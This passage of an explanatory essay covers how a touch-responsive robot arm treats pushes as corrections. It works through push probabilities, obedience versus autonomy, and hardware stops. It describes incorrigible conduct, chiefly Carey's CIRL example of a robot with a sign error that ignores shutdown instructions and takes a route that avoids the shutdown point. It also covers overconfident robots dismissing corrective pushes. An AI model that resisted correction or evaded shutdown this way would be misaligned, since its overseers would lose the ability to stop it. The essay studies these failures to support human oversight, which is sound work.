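For a robot that responds to touch, the equivalent of disabling the off switch is to classify a push as an accident. With the same push rates, the chance that the plan is wrong once someone has pushed the arm is

P(wrong given a push) = 0.8w / [0.8w + 0.04(1 − w)]

A robot that gave its plan a 5% chance of being wrong should raise that estimate to about 51% after a push. A robot that started at 0.5% should raise it only to about 9%. If continuing with a wrong plan does as much harm as continuing with a right one does good, the first robot should stop and the second should dismiss the push as an accident, even though the person may have pushed both equally hard, in the same direction and for the same reason.

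The surer robot's reasoning is sound if its confidence is justified. Over 1,000 trips, a robot whose plans are wrong 0.5% of the time makes 5 bad plans and receives 4 corrections, along with about 40 accidental bumps. If its plans are actually wrong 5% of the time, it receives 40 corrections and 38 bumps. An overconfident robot that still assumes a 0.5% error rate dismisses all of them, including the 40 pushes meant to correct its mistakes.

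The robot could notice that it was receiving 78 pushes when it expected 44. But it could explain the extra pushes by assuming that people bump it about 7% of the time instead of 4%. It can't tell from the count alone which assumption is wrong.

The push rates aren't fixed either. Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to correct a highly competent robot unnecessarily than a poor one. If unnecessary pushes rose from 4% to, say, 10%, the surer robot's estimate after a push would be about 4% instead of 9%. A good robot may therefore have some reason to discount each push more, but doing so makes its remaining errors harder to correct.

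If ignoring a correct push is more than ten times as bad as stopping for an accidental one, the surer robot should stop even though it sees only a 9% chance that its plan is wrong. More pushes can also make it stop. If the pushes are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the plan is wrong by 20, so a second push raises the robot's estimate to about 67% and a third to 98%. But several pushes can come from one accident, such as an elbow resting on the arm. And no number of pushes will change the estimate if the robot has set the chance of being wrong to exactly zero.

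### Obeying, weighing and filtering

A robot could yield to every push. This policy doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability, and it makes the robot easy for people to predict. For the well-calibrated robot above, about 40 of the 44 stops in 1,000 trips would be unnecessary, but at ten seconds each, those 40 would take less than seven minutes in total.

Unnecessary obedience can cost far more in other tasks. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to estimate what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. They define the advantage of autonomy as

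Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(person's order)]

where R is the reward to the person. Δ is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can gain only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that if people sometimes give poor orders, a robot with the right model of them does better than an obedient one. As it learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person.

This result depends on the robot's model being right. In simulations, a robot whose model was missing features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features erred toward obedience, which is safer, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

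A poor model can lead a robot to disobey. Suppose the robot can carry the mug 10, 30 or 50 centimetres above the table, and its model's only feature is height. The best height is 10 if the weight on height favours low paths and 50 if it favours high ones. No weight makes 30 the single best choice, so a robot that acts on its estimate has no reason to follow someone who wants the mug at 30, however often they push it there.

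Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders while checking whether it would also have followed them if it had relied on its model. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulation, a trial period of ten orders improved the results when the model lacked features and did no harm otherwise.

This rule concerns what the robot does, so it is compatible with the method of Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot learns less from a push it can't explain.

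Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that designers shouldn't rely on the robot's model at all for shutdown. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's objective by working with them. In Carey's example game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54.

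That robot takes the gamble whatever the person recommends. If they tell it to shut down halfway through, it carries on, because its faulty reward makes continuing look better. It may be uncertain about what the person knows, but it doesn't consider the possibility of the sign error. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of games, and the person then loses 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the other 95%.

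If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that gambles, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the point where shutdown works, it does. Carey concludes that a small, simple module, which programmers could check thoroughly, should be able to override the rest of the system, and that the robot should have no incentive to damage or avoid this module.

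Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' trial period. A robot that confuses two actions can appear to predict its owner perfectly while always choosing the worse of the two. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot may never learn to do it. The cooking robot of Zhang, Shao and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its list of actions doesn't include stopping.

The opposite policy is for the robot to ignore pushes it judges mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to have a large red off switch. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go because the pedestrian light is green, while a driver is running the red light. They argue that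 a machine should be able to refuse in such cases, but should give its reasons and, for many kinds of refusal, let a person overrule it.

Filtering works in these examples because the robot has specific evidence of a mistake, such as the approaching car. A robot that dismisses a push should have evidence like this from the push or the surroundings, not just confidence in its own plan.

### Whose push counts?

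Corrigibility concerns correction by the people responsible for the robot, but a force on the arm doesn't identify who applied it. The person pushing could be the owner, a guest, a four-year-old or a thief. Joint torques might distinguish a strong push from a weak one, but many adults push gently, so a weak push doesn't mean a child is pushing. To check authority, the robot would need something else, such as a camera, a badge or a spoken password.

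Slavkovik and colleagues set out when a user should be able to overrule a machine's refusal.

| Reason for the refusal | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The machine can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The request is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The request is inefficient | In an emergency |

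To overrule the robot, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. They can't do either by pushing, so a robot that refuses a push needs to explain why, in words or on a screen, and offer the user another way to insist.

The rule about danger to others is reasonable, because bystanders haven't agreed to the risk. But it depends on the robot assessing the danger correctly. If the robot mistakes a doll for a child, it may resist a push toward the doll that would move it away from a real person. Carey's argument applies here too, since a wrong model can produce a refusal that looks responsible.

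Authority should matter less for stopping a robot than for teaching it. A child whose fingers are under the arm should be able to push it away whether or not they are allowed to give the robot orders, and a visitor who sees the mug heading for someone's face should be able to stop it without authorisation. But neither of them should be able to change how the robot carries mugs next month. The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly limits a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machines to starting the machine, stopping it or moving it to a safe position. It also requires manufacturers to prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary.

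If anyone can stop a hospital robot, a prankster could keep halting it while it is carrying medicine. The robot could call for help after several unexplained stops, which is safer than learning to ignore people who resemble the prankster.

### Giving way, replanning and learning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the robot's response to a push as a single decision. The robot can give way now, change its plan for the current trip, or change its learned objective. It should require more evidence for changes that last longer, because wrongly giving way by two centimetres usually does little damage, while a wrong change to the objective affects every later trip.

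The required probability can be calculated from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

required probability = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

| Response | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way by two centimetres | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Change the plan for this trip | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Change the learned objective | 45 | 5 | 90% |

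These values are invented, but they illustrate the arrangement. After one push, the robot that began with a 5% chance of error reaches 51%, so it gives way and replans. The robot that began at 0.5% reaches 9%, so it gives way but keeps its plan. If the person pushes again, this second robot reaches 67% and replans too. The robots differ in how many pushes they need before replanning, but both let the person move the arm.

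A still more confident robot, which began at 0.05%, would reach only 1% after the first push and would not give way. This is a good reason to base the first decision, whether to give way, on physical dangers such as what the arm is holding and who is nearby, rather than on the robot's confidence in its plan. That confidence can influence later decisions, where mistakes do harm more slowly and are easier to correct.

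For the decision to learn, the 90% in the table should be the probability that the person has a lasting preference, not the probability that today's plan is wrong. Three pushes on one trip may show beyond doubt that someone wants the mug low this time, perhaps because the arm is blocking their view. Pushes on different days, with the mug in different places, are better evidence of a lasting preference.

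The robot also needs a way to undo each change. After giving way, the arm can move back slowly once the person indicates that they didn't mean to push it. When the robot replans, it can save the old path and return to it on request. Changes to the objective are harder to reverse. If a push raised the height weight from 0 to 0.2, the robot could subtract 0.2, but by then the person may have made other corrections in response to the lower path. It is safer to save all the weights before each change and record the push that caused it and, where possible, who pushed. For a neural network, the robot could keep the original policy and put corrections in a separate add-on, as FlowCorrect does, so that someone can switch them off.

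Existing robots use parts of this arrangement. In TATIC, by Song and colleagues, a request to guide the arm changes only part of the path, while a request to switch targets commits the robot to a new goal. Losey and colleagues' robot updates its objective from the same push that moves its arm, which makes it quick to teach. There was little reason to delay the update in their studies, because every participant was there to correct the robot.

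The main objection to waiting is that people have to repeat themselves. Someone who pushes the mug down every morning and sees it high again the next day may conclude that the robot can't learn. The robot can avoid this by asking after the first or second correction whether to keep the change. A clear yes from someone with the authority to teach it is worth more than several more pushes.

### When giving way does harm

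Some pushes would send the arm somewhere dangerous. If a person shoves the mug away from a laptop and towards a child, the robot should not follow the force. Instead of carrying on with its plan, it can stop, or give way only in safe directions. Refusing to go where someone pushes is much easier to justify than ignoring the push entirely. In most cases where following the force would be harmful, stopping respects at least part of the correction.

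In a few cases, neither following a push nor stopping is safe. Cardona and colleagues mention robots that help people stand up. If a passer-by knocks the arm while someone is leaning on it, giving way could drop the person being lifted, and stopping halfway could leave them in a position they can't hold. The robot may have to finish helping the person up, or lower them to a seat, before it responds to the passer-by. The person being lifted should still be able to stop the lift, so the robot would have to distinguish a request to stop from the weight they are putting on its arm.

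A trapped hand is the opposite case, because the arm has to move. Designers therefore have to identify the exceptions for each task in advance, and a robot that decides mid-push that it has found a new one is probably mistaken.

Yielding to a push can help a humanoid stay upright, although balance is a common reason to limit how far it yields. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid by pulling on parts of its body with a virtual spring. During a pull, the training rewards the robot for reducing the force and puts less weight on its task, which regains its full weight when the pull ends. Under constant pulls, the trained robot yielded further than comparable controllers and then resumed its task. Under stronger pulls, it also completed its task more often than they did.

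*CompliantWBC* (2026) reports that a real humanoid kept its balance under large pushes while walking. In simulation, a robot with a stiffer controller collapsed under such pushes. When an operator handed the real robot a bar weighing 100 newtons, the robot gave way at the wrists, spread the load through its torso and hips, and steadied its walk. So a designer can't assume that a humanoid must resist people to stay on its feet.

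However, CompliantBot keeps its original instructions. If someone pulls it back while it is walking towards a child, it will yield and then set off towards the child again. It lets people move it, but it isn't corrigible in the sense of accepting a change to what it is doing. A humanoid could combine this kind of controller with a rule against resuming after a firm pull until someone confirms that it should.

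### Why a stop inferred from touch can't replace a hardware stop

To stop in response to a request made by pushing, a robot has to detect the push, interpret it correctly and pass the result to a working controller. TATIC misses about one stop request in nine, and it was tested on contacts that the robot had already detected. If a robot also failed to detect 5% of stop requests, it would respond to only about 84% of them. Song and colleagues distinguish their stop, which holds the arm still while the controller keeps running, from a hardware safety stop.

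The main weakness is that one fault can cause both the dangerous movement and the failure to stop, and better accuracy would not remove it. Suppose a software error reverses the sign of the estimated force. A person who presses the arm down appears to be lifting it, so an arm under admittance control moves up against their hand, and pressing harder drives it up faster. A stop button with its own circuit would still work because it doesn't use the force estimate.

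The Machinery Regulation requires this kind of independence for self-propelled machines. Where safety requires it, they must have an emergency device with a fully independent and easily accessible control that can slow and stop the machine if the main device fails. A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically if it doesn't receive a validation signal within a set time. These rules don't apply to an arm bolted to a table, but they show another weakness of touch. A remote-controlled machine stops when it loses contact with its operator, but a robot that relies on touch and loses that sense registers no contact, exactly as it would if nobody were pushing it.

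A hardware stop comes close to the small, separate module that Carey recommends, because it doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs about its plan or the person's reasons. It would therefore stop the arm however sure the robot was. But someone has to be able to reach it, and a person with one hand pinned under the arm may not, though they can still push. The arm therefore needs both a hardware stop and a response to touch, built so that the touch response can add ways to stop the robot but can never block or delay the hardware stop.
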